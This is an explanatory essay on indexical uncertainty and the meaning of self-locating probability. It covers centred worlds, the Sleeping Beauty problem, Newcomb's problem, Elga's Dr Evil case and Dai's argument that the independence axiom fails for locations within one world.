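# Indexical uncertainty, the meaning of probability, and the role of probability in updateless decision theory

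## Uncertainty about which world is actual and about where one is in it

Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, as distinct from uncertainty about what the world is like. A passenger who wakes on a night train may know the whole timetable and still not know which station is outside the window. The name comes from indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" that pick out different things depending on who uses them and when. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Its standard tools fit uncertainty about the world well enough, but it is much less clear whether they also fit indexical uncertainty, and puzzles about amnesia and duplicated people have made this question hard to ignore.

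### Worlds, and places in them

A possible world is one complete way that everything, past and future, could be. It rains in Oslo tomorrow in some possible worlds and stays dry in others. Many philosophers identify a proposition with the set of worlds where it is true, so believing that it will rain in Oslo tomorrow means believing that one's own world is in the set where it does. On this view, learning something means ruling out worlds. It seems that a person who had ruled out every world but one would have nothing left to learn.

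*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (David Lewis, 1979) gives a counterexample. Two gods inhabit the same world and know which world it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that perhaps they see every part of their world equally well and so can't tell from which point they are looking. If one of them found out which god he was, he would learn something without ruling out any more worlds, because he already knew which world was actual.

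Adding a second world, exactly like the first except that the gods have traded places, does not reduce each god's ignorance to uncertainty about which world he lives in. Lewis grants the second world for the sake of argument and lets the god know that it isn't his. The god's own world still has two mountains, and for all he knows he could be on either.

Ordinary life has milder versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry also describes a professor who knows that the department meeting starts at noon but sits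 motionless in his office at noon until he realises that it starts *now*.

Philosophers usually represent what the gods are missing with a centred world, which is a possible world plus a marked location in it, normally a person at a time. Lewis traced the device to W. V. Quine, who considered a cat running from a dog. The cat wants to be on the roof and fears the dog's jaws. If a world contains two similar cats, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws, it is unclear whether the cat wants that world or fears it. Marking one of the cats solves the puzzle, because the world with the mark on the roof is a different centred world from the one with the mark in the jaws. In the same way, the gods' single world gives two centred worlds, and each god is uncertain between them. Centred worlds can also represent beliefs about the world, since the proposition that it rains in Oslo includes every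 location in every world where it rains there.

### Credence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An agent's credences over a set of alternatives, exactly one of which is true, add up to 1. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets this out with a table of acts and states (a state being a way things might stand, independently of the act):

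$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the agent's credence in state $s$ and $U(a,s)$ is the utility of doing $a$ when $s$ holds. The rule is to choose an act with the highest total.

Lewis gives an example in which the states have to be locations. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac borrowed from Perry, is lost in a library. He knows he is either on the sixth floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or low in the stacks of the Widener library, where the way out is up. He has learned from the books that each library has an amnesiac lost in it. Each man may go up or down, so there are four sorts of world, but Lingens has eight cases to consider because he may be either man in each. If both men go down, the Stanford man escapes and the Widener man does not, in the same world. If Lingens cares only about his own escape, a utility assigned to that world as a whole cannot guide him, but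 utilities assigned to centred worlds can. If escape has a utility of 1, staying lost has a utility of 0, and $p$ is his credence that he is at Stanford, then going down has expected utility $p$ and going up has $1-p$. At $p = 0.6$, he should go down.

Some philosophers deny that beliefs of this kind have any role in explaining action. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, take the case of a man whose trousers are on fire while a friend looks on. Both believe that this man's trousers are burning, and both want him to drop and roll. Only the man himself can directly make that happen, and Cappelen and Dever hold that this difference in ability explains why only he rolls. Their explanation works for the fire but seems to work less well for Lingens, even if he is a kind man who wants both amnesiacs to get out. The man at Stanford wants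 the man at Stanford to go downstairs and is able to make him go, but he stays where he is, unsure what to do.

Lewis thought that decision theory would need "very little" change to handle self-location. Centred worlds would replace worlds, and the rest of the theory would stay the same. That looks right for a single choice at a single moment, but a difficulty arises when the agent learns.

### Updating

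The standard rule for learning is conditionalization. On learning some evidence $E$, the agent replaces its old credence in a claim $A$ by its old credence in $A$ *given* $E$:

$$P_{new}(A) = P_{old}(A \mid E) = \frac{P_{old}(A \text{ and } E)}{P_{old}(E)}$$

In effect, the agent rules out the possibilities in which $E$ is false and scales up its credences in the rest so that they add up to 1, keeping their proportions. Someone who has rolled a fair die without seeing the result has credence 1/6 in a six. When a friend reports that the number is even, they rule out one, three and five, and their credence in a six rises to 1/3.

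Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. That is harmless for a claim about the atomic number of lead, which stays true if it was ever true. But at half past eleven Perry's professor is certain of "it is not now noon", and if he only conditionalized, he would still be certain of it at noon and miss his meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the rule needs amending or supplementing for beliefs about one's own place in time, but not on how to do it. One family of proposals ties Thursday's credence in "it rained yesterday" to Wednesday's credence in "it is raining today". Another first updates credences in claims about the world, such as rain on Wednesday, and then derives credences about one's place in time from those.

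### Sleeping Beauty

Much of the argument depends on one case, the Sleeping Beauty problem. Adam Elga brought it to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). He credited the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learnt of such examples from Arnold Zuboff. The game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had published an equivalent problem in 1997. The day-by-day version used here follows *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024).

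On Sunday the researchers explain the experiment to Sleeping Beauty, and she goes to sleep. They toss a fair coin. On Monday morning they wake her, whatever the result. On Monday evening they give her a potion that puts her back to sleep and erases her memory of that day. If the coin landed heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, and she can't tell this awakening from Monday's. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

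The potion matters because it stops her from telling a second awakening from a first. Elga remarks that no such drug need exist, so long as she believes the set-up is as described. He argues that the timing of the toss should not matter, because the researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands and could just as well toss it after that.

On waking, Beauty could be in any of three situations, which Elga labels H1 (heads, Monday), T1 (tails, Monday) and T2 (tails, Tuesday). T1 and T2 belong to the same possible world, so there are two possible worlds but three centred worlds. Halfers and thirders disagree about how she should divide her credence among the three. Halfing keeps the prior probability of each world and divides it among that world's locations, which gives 1/2 to H1 and 1/4 each to T1 and T2. Thirding weights each location by the prior probability of its world and then normalizes,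 which gives 1/3 to each. These rules are also called the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), respectively.

Elga sided with the thirders and concluded, contrary to Lewis, that introducing centred worlds does change decision theory. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and on Elga's view it should be 1/3 when she first wakes on Monday, although she has learnt nothing that rules out a world and has not yet taken the drug.

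A variant due to Nick Bostrom replaces amnesia with copying. In Stuart Armstrong's version (2017), from *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, no Beauty exists at the start. A machine, the "incubator", tosses a fair coin and creates one Beauty on heads, or two on tails, in separate and identical rooms. There are again two worlds and three locations, with rooms in place of days, but no Beauty was there beforehand to hold a credence of 1/2. Armstrong calls the coin's even odds the "non-anthropic" probabilities, the ones that an outsider who existed in neither world would give. The copies also have less reason to share each other's interests than one woman has on two successive days, and that can change what they ought to do.

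### Acts, plans and Newcomb's problem

Beauty can think about what to do at two different moments. On waking, she can ask which act is best given everything she now believes. On Sunday, she can ask which plan is best. A plan, or policy, is a rule that specifies what to do for every observation the agent might make. To evaluate a plan, the agent works out what would happen in each possible world if it followed the plan, and weights each result by the probability it gave that world before observing anything. A plan that scores highest is *ex ante* optimal, meaning best as judged in advance. Beauty's awakenings are indistinguishable, so she can't plan to press a button on Monday but not on Tuesday. She can only choose one response to waking up (or one way of randomising), which will take effect once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails.

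In everyday cases, deciding in advance and deciding at the time of acting lead to the same act. Suppose a person plans to take an umbrella if and only if the forecast is for rain. If she hears a forecast of rain, taking the umbrella is also the best act by her updated credences, because what she does after that forecast makes no difference in the worlds where the forecast was dry. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the best-known case where planning in advance and deciding at the time can lead to different acts.

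An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds \$1,000, and an opaque one holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that is right three times in four. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.75 × \$1,000,000 = \$750,000, and two-boxing has 0.25 × \$1,000,000 + \$1,000 = \$251,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

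Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent cannot change that now. Let $q$ be the agent's credence that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth $q$ × \$1,000,000 in expectation, and two-boxing is worth \$1,000 more whatever $q$ is. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes, even while expecting the opaque one to be empty.

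An agent that could have bound itself before the prediction would have bound itself to one-boxing, so the *ex ante* optimal plan is to take one box, and CDT departs from it. Cooper and colleagues note, however, that if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, an agent using CDT to plan at any time after birth would still plan to two-box, because the plan would come too late to affect the prediction. When they speak of the *ex ante* optimal plan, they therefore judge plans as EDT would, counting what the choice of a plan reveals about the prediction. Followers of EDT tend to leave Newcomb's problem richer, and they use this as an argument against CDT. Preston Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, replies that this kind of success does not generalize and so does not vindicate EDT. Newcomb's problem can also involve uncertainty about self-location, because if the predictor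 works by simulating the agent, the agent may not know whether it is in front of the boxes or inside the simulation.

### Three things a probability can be about

These cases involve three sorts of uncertainty, which are easy to confuse because all three are written as numbers between 0 and 1.

Before she falls asleep, Beauty is uncertain only about the coin. Her 1/2 is a probability over worlds, and both halfers and thirders accept it. The two gods already know which world is actual. If one of them gives even odds to being on the tallest mountain, his 1/2 is a self-locating probability, which is a probability over places within a single world. When Beauty wakes, she has both kinds of uncertainty. Her case is hard because her credence in "it is Tuesday" depends both on how likely tails is and on how she divides the probability of tails between Monday and Tuesday. Armstrong doubts that probability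 is the right tool here. He points out that, over many repetitions, counting the awakenings at which Beauty guesses correctly favours 1/3, while counting the experiments in which she guesses correctly favours 1/2, and the idea of frequency doesn't determine which to count.

The remaining sort is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Suppose the researchers replace the coin with the billionth digit of pi, and wake Beauty twice if it is odd. She hasn't looked it up, so even odds seem sensible. But the digit is the same in every possible world, so a credence spread over worlds would have to give its true value probability 1. An agent that can read its own program but has not yet worked out what the program will do is logically uncertain about its own next act. Lewis recognized this problem in his framework. All true sums hold in every possible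 world, yet a person can believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without having any view on what 123 and 456 add up to. He said that he did not know the proper treatment and left the problem open.

Two questions follow. The first is what a probability over locations could mean when the coin's result and the world are fixed, and the only uncertainty is which of several identical awakenings is one's own. The second is whether an agent that picks a whole plan and never updates, as updateless decision theory proposes, needs any of the three kinds of probability. Beauty's calculation on Sunday used the odds of the coin and the results of her plan in each world, and she didn't need a credence that today is Tuesday.

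## What a probability of being in one place rather than another could measure

When Beauty wakes, halfers and thirders assign different probabilities to the three situations she could be in. A thirder gives each awakening its world's full prior probability of 1/2 and then rescales, while a halfer splits each world's 1/2 among its awakenings. The last column below shows her credence in heads after she learns that it is Monday and conditionalizes.

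| Rule | H1 | T1 | T2 | Heads, on learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

Authors use the label SIA in two senses. Bostrom uses it only for the shift of probability towards worlds with more observers, and he needs SSA as well to divide each world's probability among its observers. Armstrong uses it for the two combined, and this combined rule is the one that gives 1/3 to each awakening.

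### Elga's argument and Lewis's reply

Elga reaches 1/3 in two steps. Suppose someone tells Beauty on waking that the coin landed tails. She is then in T1 or T2, which feel exactly alike and belong to the same world, so she should give them equal credence. Conditionalizing keeps proportions, so T1 and T2 must have been equal before she heard the news. Suppose instead that someone tells her it is Monday. The researchers can wait until Monday night to toss the coin, so her credence in heads should be 1/2, as it would be for any fair coin not yet tossed. By the same reasoning, H1 and T1 must have been equal beforehand. All three are therefore equal, at 1/3.

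In a 2001 reply, Lewis agreed that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence but disagreed about when Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. He argued that she knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. That leaves 1/4 each for T1 and T2, and learning that it is Monday then raises her credence in heads to 2/3. Lewis accepted this result even if the researchers have not yet tossed the coin. In his view, learning that it is Monday gives Beauty evidence about the future, because she learns that she is not yet in it.

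In *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, Kierland and Monton (2003) call the 2/3 implausible and report that many share their opinion. The result becomes less plausible as the number of awakenings grows. If tails led to 1,000 awakenings, Lewis's Beauty would become 1000/1001 confident, on learning that it was Monday, that a fair coin not yet tossed would land heads. Double halfers avoid this by keeping heads at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. This requires giving up conditionalization, which Kierland and Monton think is sometimes right in cases of memory loss and self-location.

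Elga grants that Beauty learns nothing on waking that rules out a world. He explains the shift by saying that her place in time has become relevant to the coin. If she had wondered on Sunday whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, the answer would have made no difference to her credence in heads. On waking, her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is the average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. Any credence in Tuesday would make the average less than 1/2, as long as she keeps the 1/2 for Monday. This conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, which implies that someone who is certain she will have a particular credence tomorrow, without new information or any mental mishap in between, should have it today. Elga's Beauty is certain on Sunday that she will have credence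 1/3 on Monday, but her Sunday credence is 1/2.

### Counting awakenings and counting experiments

Both arguments leave open what the probability measures. A long-run frequency is the obvious candidate for many probabilities, but Armstrong pointed out that the frequency here depends on whether one counts awakenings or experiments. If the coin lands heads in 500 of 1,000 experiments, heads accounts for half of the experiments but only a third of the 1,500 awakenings.

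The probabilities in the halfer's table are all frequencies too. If you pick one of the 1,000 experiments at random and then pick one of its awakenings at random, you get H1 half the time and T1 and T2 a quarter of the time each. If you pick directly from all 1,500 awakenings, you get each a third of the time. Both are valid ways to draw a sample, but nobody draws Beauty's present awakening in either way.

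Calibration also depends on whether we count awakenings or experiments. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Suppose the experiment is run 1,000 times, the coin lands heads in 500 of them, and Beauty writes her credence in heads on a slip of paper at every awakening. Then 500 of the 1,500 slips will come from heads awakenings, so the calibrated credence is 1/3. If the researchers keep only one slip per experiment, the calibrated credence is 1/2.

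Kierland and Monton use a finer measure. They score a credence by the squared distance between it and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 or 0, so a lower score is better. (With plain distance in place of squared distance, a person could almost always improve her expected score by jumping to complete certainty, which seems perverse.) If Beauty has credence $p$ in heads whenever she wakes, her score is $(1-p)^2$ at a heads awakening and $p^2$ at each tails awakening. The tails world has two scores, which she can either add or average:

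$$E_{total} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p^2 + p^2)$$

$$E_{average} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p^2 + p^2}{2}$$

The total is lowest at $p = 1/3$, where it is 1/3, compared with 3/8 at $p = 1/2$. The average is lowest at $p = 1/2$, where it is 1/4, compared with 5/18 at $p = 1/3$. Kierland and Monton conclude that both answers are permissible for Beauty and that halfers and thirders have different epistemic goals.

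Their case for averaging is that Beauty should care only about the accuracy of her current opinion. She can't tell which awakening this is, so she takes the average over each world's awakenings as her best guess of that accuracy. But giving each world's average a weight of 1/2 assumes that a waking Beauty is as likely to be in the heads world as in the tails world, which is the halfer's view. A thirder who also cared only about her current opinion would give each of the three awakenings equal weight, minimize $\tfrac{1}{3}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}p^2$, and get 1/3 again. So accuracy doesn't seem to settle the matter unless Beauty already has a self-locating probability to put into the calculation. A later paper, *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom*, argues that halfing, but not thirding, is dominated even in average accuracy, which means roughly that some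 rival does better however things turn out.

Kierland and Monton do favour an answer when the second location belongs to somebody else. In their case of Duplicating Beauty, God tosses a fair coin and, on tails, creates a copy of Beauty on a copy of Earth. They favour 1/2 because Beauty has no epistemic reason to care about another person's inaccuracy. They also think that the reasoning behind 1/3 gives badly wrong answers when there are many copies. With 999 duplicates on tails, it would lower her credence in heads to about 1/1000, and her credence would stay low even if she knew that the coin favoured heads. A thirder should also grow ever closer to certain that the whole world splits into a billion copies every second, however unlikely that seems at first. Frank Arntzenius, a thirder about duplication, told them that he avoids this by giving the splitting hypothesis a prior probability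 of exactly 0. They reply that he would then remain unmoved even if God came to Earth and announced that the hypothesis was true.

### What the bet pays

Perhaps a credence is the odds at which someone would bet. Let the researchers offer Beauty, at each awakening, a ticket that costs $p$ dollars and pays \$1 if the coin landed heads. If $n$ of these tickets count when the coin lands tails, her expected gain, as seen from Sunday, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}np$. She breaks even at $p = 1/(n+1)$. If every ticket counts, $n$ is 2 and the fair price is 1/3. If the researchers honour only Monday's ticket, $n$ is 1 and the fair price is 1/2. A halfer and a thirder planning on Sunday would agree on all of this, so the fair price does not show which of them is right. (What each would pay on waking also depends on whether she follows CDT or EDT.)

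Money is an awkward stake because its value can depend on the outcome of the bet. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) imagines measuring the probability of hyperinflation by offering people a choice between \$1 if there is none and \$10 if there is. Most people would take the \$1 even if they thought hyperinflation quite likely, since \$10 would then buy very little. Matolcsi is still sympathetic to betting definitions. He considers even anticipating an event a kind of bet, in which one stakes time on thinking about what would follow from it. He therefore tries a stake that keeps its value, a piece of chocolate eaten on the spot.

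At each awakening, Beauty chooses between two offers: a chocolate if the coin landed heads, or a chocolate if a new random number between 0 and 1 is below $p$. Her probability of heads is the $p$ at which she has no preference. Choosing heads gives her one chocolate in the heads world and none in the tails world, which is worth half a chocolate in expectation. The value of choosing the random number depends on how much she values eating a second, identical chocolate after forgetting the first.

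If the second chocolate is worth as much as the first, the generator gives her $p$ chocolates on average in the heads world and $2p$ in the tails world. She is indifferent when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

so $p = 1/3$. But she may think that having the same experience twice, with the first time forgotten, is no better than having it once. What matters in the tails world is then the chance of at least one chocolate, which is $1-(1-p)^2$:

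$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-p)^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This simplifies to $3p - p^2 = 1$, whose solution between 0 and 1 is $p = (3-\sqrt{5})/2$, or about 0.382. Someone who thinks the repeat adds half as much value again would get about 0.354. Matolcsi's own intuition is between the two extremes.

No halfer or thirder has argued that Beauty's credence should be 0.382. That number also depends on how the bet is run. If the generator ran only once per experiment and its result stood for both days, a Beauty who placed no value on the repeat would be indifferent at exactly 1/2. One commenter on Matolcsi's post objects that winning hypothetical bets is different from measuring how likely something is. This seems right for hyperinflation, where the dollar bet clearly gives a distorted measure of an opinion that people hold anyway. It is harder to say of Beauty, because there is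 no agreed number for the chocolate bet to distort.

Matolcsi also considers a stake that doesn't involve forgetting: a new happy planet that appears somewhere far away. Planets add up across awakenings, so Beauty's probability is 1/3 again. But when the question is whether one is in a simulation, it isn't clear whether the planet should appear inside the simulation or outside it. For questions like this, he declines to give a probability and asks which bet or act is on offer.

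### Dr Evil and his duplicate

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga 2004) argues for a particular probability without appealing to bets or long-run frequencies. Dr Evil is on his moon base, preparing to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. They have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and the duplicate is reading the same message at the same moment. They will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Dr Evil knows that they never lie. Elga thinks that Dr Evil should give equal credence to being Dr Evil and to being the duplicate, and that he should surrender.

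The principle behind this is that two centred worlds should get equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and are indistinguishable from the inside. Elga limits it to a single possible world because, if it applied across possible worlds, everyone would have to give being a brain in a vat as much credence as living an ordinary life.

His argument concerns a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication, and both men wake up feeling the same. Elga makes three claims about the credences Al should have on waking:

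1. His credence in heads is 10%.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, is 10%.
3. His credence in heads, given that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, is 10%.

"Tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" are each nine times as likely as "heads and Al", by the second and third claims respectively. The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, and since tails has 90% in total, each gets 45%. "Heads and Al" then gets 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

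Elga defends the third claim, the controversial one, with another story. This time the researchers let only one man wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and put the other in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. Elga says the man who wakes should keep his credence in heads at 10% rather than think, "I remember being Al, so I'm Al, so the coin landed heads." Somebody was going to wake up with Al's memories however the coin landed, so having them is no evidence about the toss.

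Elga admits some discomfort with the consequences. Dr Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as him, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. The Defense Force could have responded with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil with millions.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that Elga mistakes uncertainty for risk, a distinction that goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot the same precise probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain because nobody has grounds to give it a precise probability. Weatherson thinks Dr Evil's question about himself is uncertain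 in this sense, and that we should not derive a precise guide to action from ignorance.

His alternative is to represent an opinion by a range of probabilities. Dr Evil can then treat the two possibilities alike without giving each a probability of 0.5, because he can give both the range from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1. Ranges would also help if Dr Evil had made infinitely many duplicates. Elga's principle would give each duplicate the same probability, which would have to be 0, although the probability of being one of them is 1. But a range gives Dr Evil less help with his decision. If Dr Evil's credence in being the duplicate ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, expected utility may favour surrender at one end and defiance at the other.

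Weatherson also rejects what Elga says about the coma. He compares Al with Jane, whose friend Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows nothing about horses. When she hears from the party next door that Mack has won, she learns that his die landed on two if and only if horse number two won the race. Her credence about the die was precisely 1/6, but now it seems to become as vague as her opinion about the horse. Similarly, the man who wakes learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his 10% credence in heads may become vague too. The comparison is imperfect because Mack might have lost, so the party gives Jane evidence about the race, whereas someone was certain to wake up with Al's memories.

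Schwarz, in *Indifference*, is not convinced that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty, but he rejects the principle too. He points out that, under Elga's principle, a sceptic who wanted to shake someone's belief that she has hands would only need the money and skill to build a brain in a vat with the same experiences as hers. Nobody can be very sure that no such brain will ever exist, so he thinks the principle would leave everyone less sure of having hands than they ought to be.

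### Whether reason fixes the number at all

Adlam (2024) goes further than Weatherson, arguing in *Against Self-Location* that nothing constrains these credences except, perhaps, the laws of probability. Her claim covers only pure cases, in which all the candidate locations belong to one world and their occupants can't tell themselves apart. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is does not face a pure case, because waking at seven and waking at eight are different ways the world could have gone, and biology makes one more likely than the other. Dr Evil's case is pure, while Sleeping Beauty's is mixed, and Adlam mostly leaves hers aside, though she thinks her view favours the double halfers.

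Part of her argument is about bets. Imagine that five copies of a woman each get a number from the set 1, 1, 2, 4, 10 and spend a year in a coma, on rations in proportion to their numbers. On waking, each must bet on her own number. They think alike, so they will all bet alike. If they want the most winnings added up over the five, they should bet on 1, since two of them will win. But suppose they care about each copy in proportion to her body mass. If the heaviest weighs more than the two lightest together, they should bet on 10. In general, if $c_i$ is how much they care about copy $i$'s winnings, they should bet as if the probability of being that copy were

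$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

Once people have settled what they care about, they can't learn anything more about the probability of being in one place rather than another from an experiment. But a gambler who knows exactly what she wants may still need to toss a coin that might be biased many times to learn which odds to accept.

The rest of the argument is about evidence. A well-known weakness of principles of indifference is that their answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If someone drops a needle on a wooden floor, the probability that it crosses a crack depends on whether one treats all its angles or all its vertical extents as equally likely. The way the person drops the needle determines which assumption is right. Self-location involves no comparable process. The Defense Force made a duplicate, but nothing placed a person in Dr Evil's body rather than the other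 one. David Builes defends indifference on the ground that there can be no reason to favour either location. Adlam replies that only balanced reasons support equal credence, and that having balanced reasons is different from it being impossible to have any.

People who regard self-locating credences as ordinary beliefs can grant much of this. A number may still express a belief even if reason does not fix it. Schwarz notes that Bayesian updating tells people how to revise their opinions but not where to start, so someone who began completely certain that the world is five minutes old would stay certain whatever she saw. Her opinion would still be a belief, and a false one. Dr Evil's question also has an answer, which he will find out if he refuses to surrender, because ten minutes later he will either be suffering or not.

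Suppose there are 999 duplicates, all facing torture, and the man reading the message cares only about himself. Intuitively, he should be more frightened than if there were only one duplicate. On Adlam's view he may be, but he would be just as rational if he felt perfectly safe, even though 999 of the 1,000 men who thought they were safe would be wrong. This intuition seems to be the best reason for treating such credences as beliefs that can be better or worse. Adlam would say that it comes from everyday cases, where some process does put people where they are, and that it is no guide to this one.

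Adlam discusses a similar challenge. If a woman knows that none of the 1,000 people she might be is a simulation, she can be certain that she isn't one. If exactly one of them is, it seems that she should be nearly certain. Adlam replies that the certainty in the first case may concern something impersonal, that experiences like the woman's are not compatible with being a simulation. That claim is plainly false in the second case, so the certainty doesn't gradually weaken into near-certainty. This reply is consistent, but the woman is asking the same question about herself both times. It would be odd if changing one person in a thousand took her from certainty to having no guidance at all.

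Adlam thinks experience could not teach her the right number, because an observer who can be followed from trial to trial has a history that picks her out, and the case is then no longer pure. A different set-up avoids this problem. Every night, researchers replace each person with two copies who keep all her memories, and they dye one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Each morning, before they look in a mirror, the two copies share every past result, so the past does not tell them apart. After 100 nights, about 96% of the people will remember between 40 and 60 blue mornings, which looks like good evidence for even odds if every person counts equally. If each blue-haired copy instead had nine times the weight of her green-haired twin, nearly all the weight would belong to people who remember about 90 blue mornings, and their records would seem to support odds of nine to one.

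## Whether the independence axiom holds for locations within a world

A self-locating probability can guide a choice only if the agent has a utility to multiply it by. Averaging utilities over locations, as in Lingens's choice between going up and going down, assumes that the value of what happens at one location doesn't depend on what happens at the others. For possible worlds, this assumption comes from the independence axiom, one of the four axioms behind the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Wei Dai, who later proposed updateless decision theory, argued in 2009 that the reasons for accepting the axiom no longer apply when the probabilities are about locations.

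### Why the axiom is plausible for worlds

Let $pA + (1-p)C$ stand for a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise, and let $\succ$ mean that the agent prefers what is on the left. The axiom states that for any $A$, $B$ and $C$, and any $p$ above 0,

$$A \succ B \iff pA + (1-p)C \;\succ\; pB + (1-p)C.$$

The two gambles on the right differ only in what they give with probability $p$, so $C$ should not affect the choice between them. Anyone who maximizes expected utility obeys the axiom, because $C$ adds the same amount, $(1-p)U(C)$, to the expected utility of each gamble.

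Von Neumann and Morgenstern's set-up implied the independence axiom, but they never stated it. Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* dates the first explicit versions to 1950. The main argument for the axiom was already in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. They argued that the alternatives in a gamble are mutually exclusive, so they cannot complement each other. A right shoe makes a left shoe more valuable to someone who gets both, but not to someone who gets only one or the other. The economist Paul Samuelson hesitated to accept the axiom until he had done "much brooding over the magic words" *mutually exclusive*.

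HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates this with two travel agencies. One gives its customers a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Both agencies then announce that one customer in five will get vouchers for London theatres instead of the ticket. The vouchers go well with a trip to London, but no customer gets both, so you should still choose the Paris agency. If those customers got the vouchers as well as the ticket, you might sensibly switch to the London agency.

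The argument works for possible worlds because only one of them is actual. If the coin lands heads, what would have happened after tails never happens. People sometimes violate the axiom when choosing between ordinary gambles, and some theorists defend those choices, but the fact that the worlds are mutually exclusive is at least a reason to accept the axiom.

The fact that only one of a gamble's possible outcomes happens is not a reason to accept the independence axiom for locations, because outcomes at different locations in a world can all happen. If Sleeping Beauty's coin lands tails, for example, the Monday and Tuesday outcomes both happen. Economists have a similar condition for bundles of goods, which Fishburn and Wakker call conjoint independence. It requires that a preference between two bundles not depend on the components they have in common. This condition has the same mathematical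 form as independence between uncertain events, but it isn't expected to hold for goods such as shoes, because whether someone prefers a left shoe to a right one can depend on which shoe they already have.

### Two kinds of interaction

Dai (2002) had already raised the problem on a mailing list. Two copies of a person, A and B, each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are, and the person keeps what both copies win. Under option 1, A wins a good television and B wins a stereo. Under option 2, A wins a worse television and B wins the good one. Suppose that, on their own, the good television is worth 10, the worse one 8 and the stereo 6. With even odds of being A or B, option 1 has an expected value of 8 and option 2 has an expected value of 9. But the copies think alike, so both will choose the same option, and the person will get either a good television and a stereo,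 worth perhaps 14, or two televisions, worth perhaps 11.

Dai had first blamed the self-sampling assumption, but in this message he retracted this and said that he had forgotten to use game theory. If one copy expects the other to choose option 1, it should do the same, because switching would leave the person with either a worse television and a stereo, or two good televisions. The calculation still uses even odds, but they now multiply the value of everything the person wins.

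Dai (2009) generalized the point in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. Locations in one world can interact physically. When they do, what the agent does at one location changes what an act brings about at another, so "the consequences of a choice at a location" has no definite meaning. Locations can also interact in the agent's preferences. The *utility* of those consequences then has no definite meaning, because the value of a result at one location depends on the results elsewhere.

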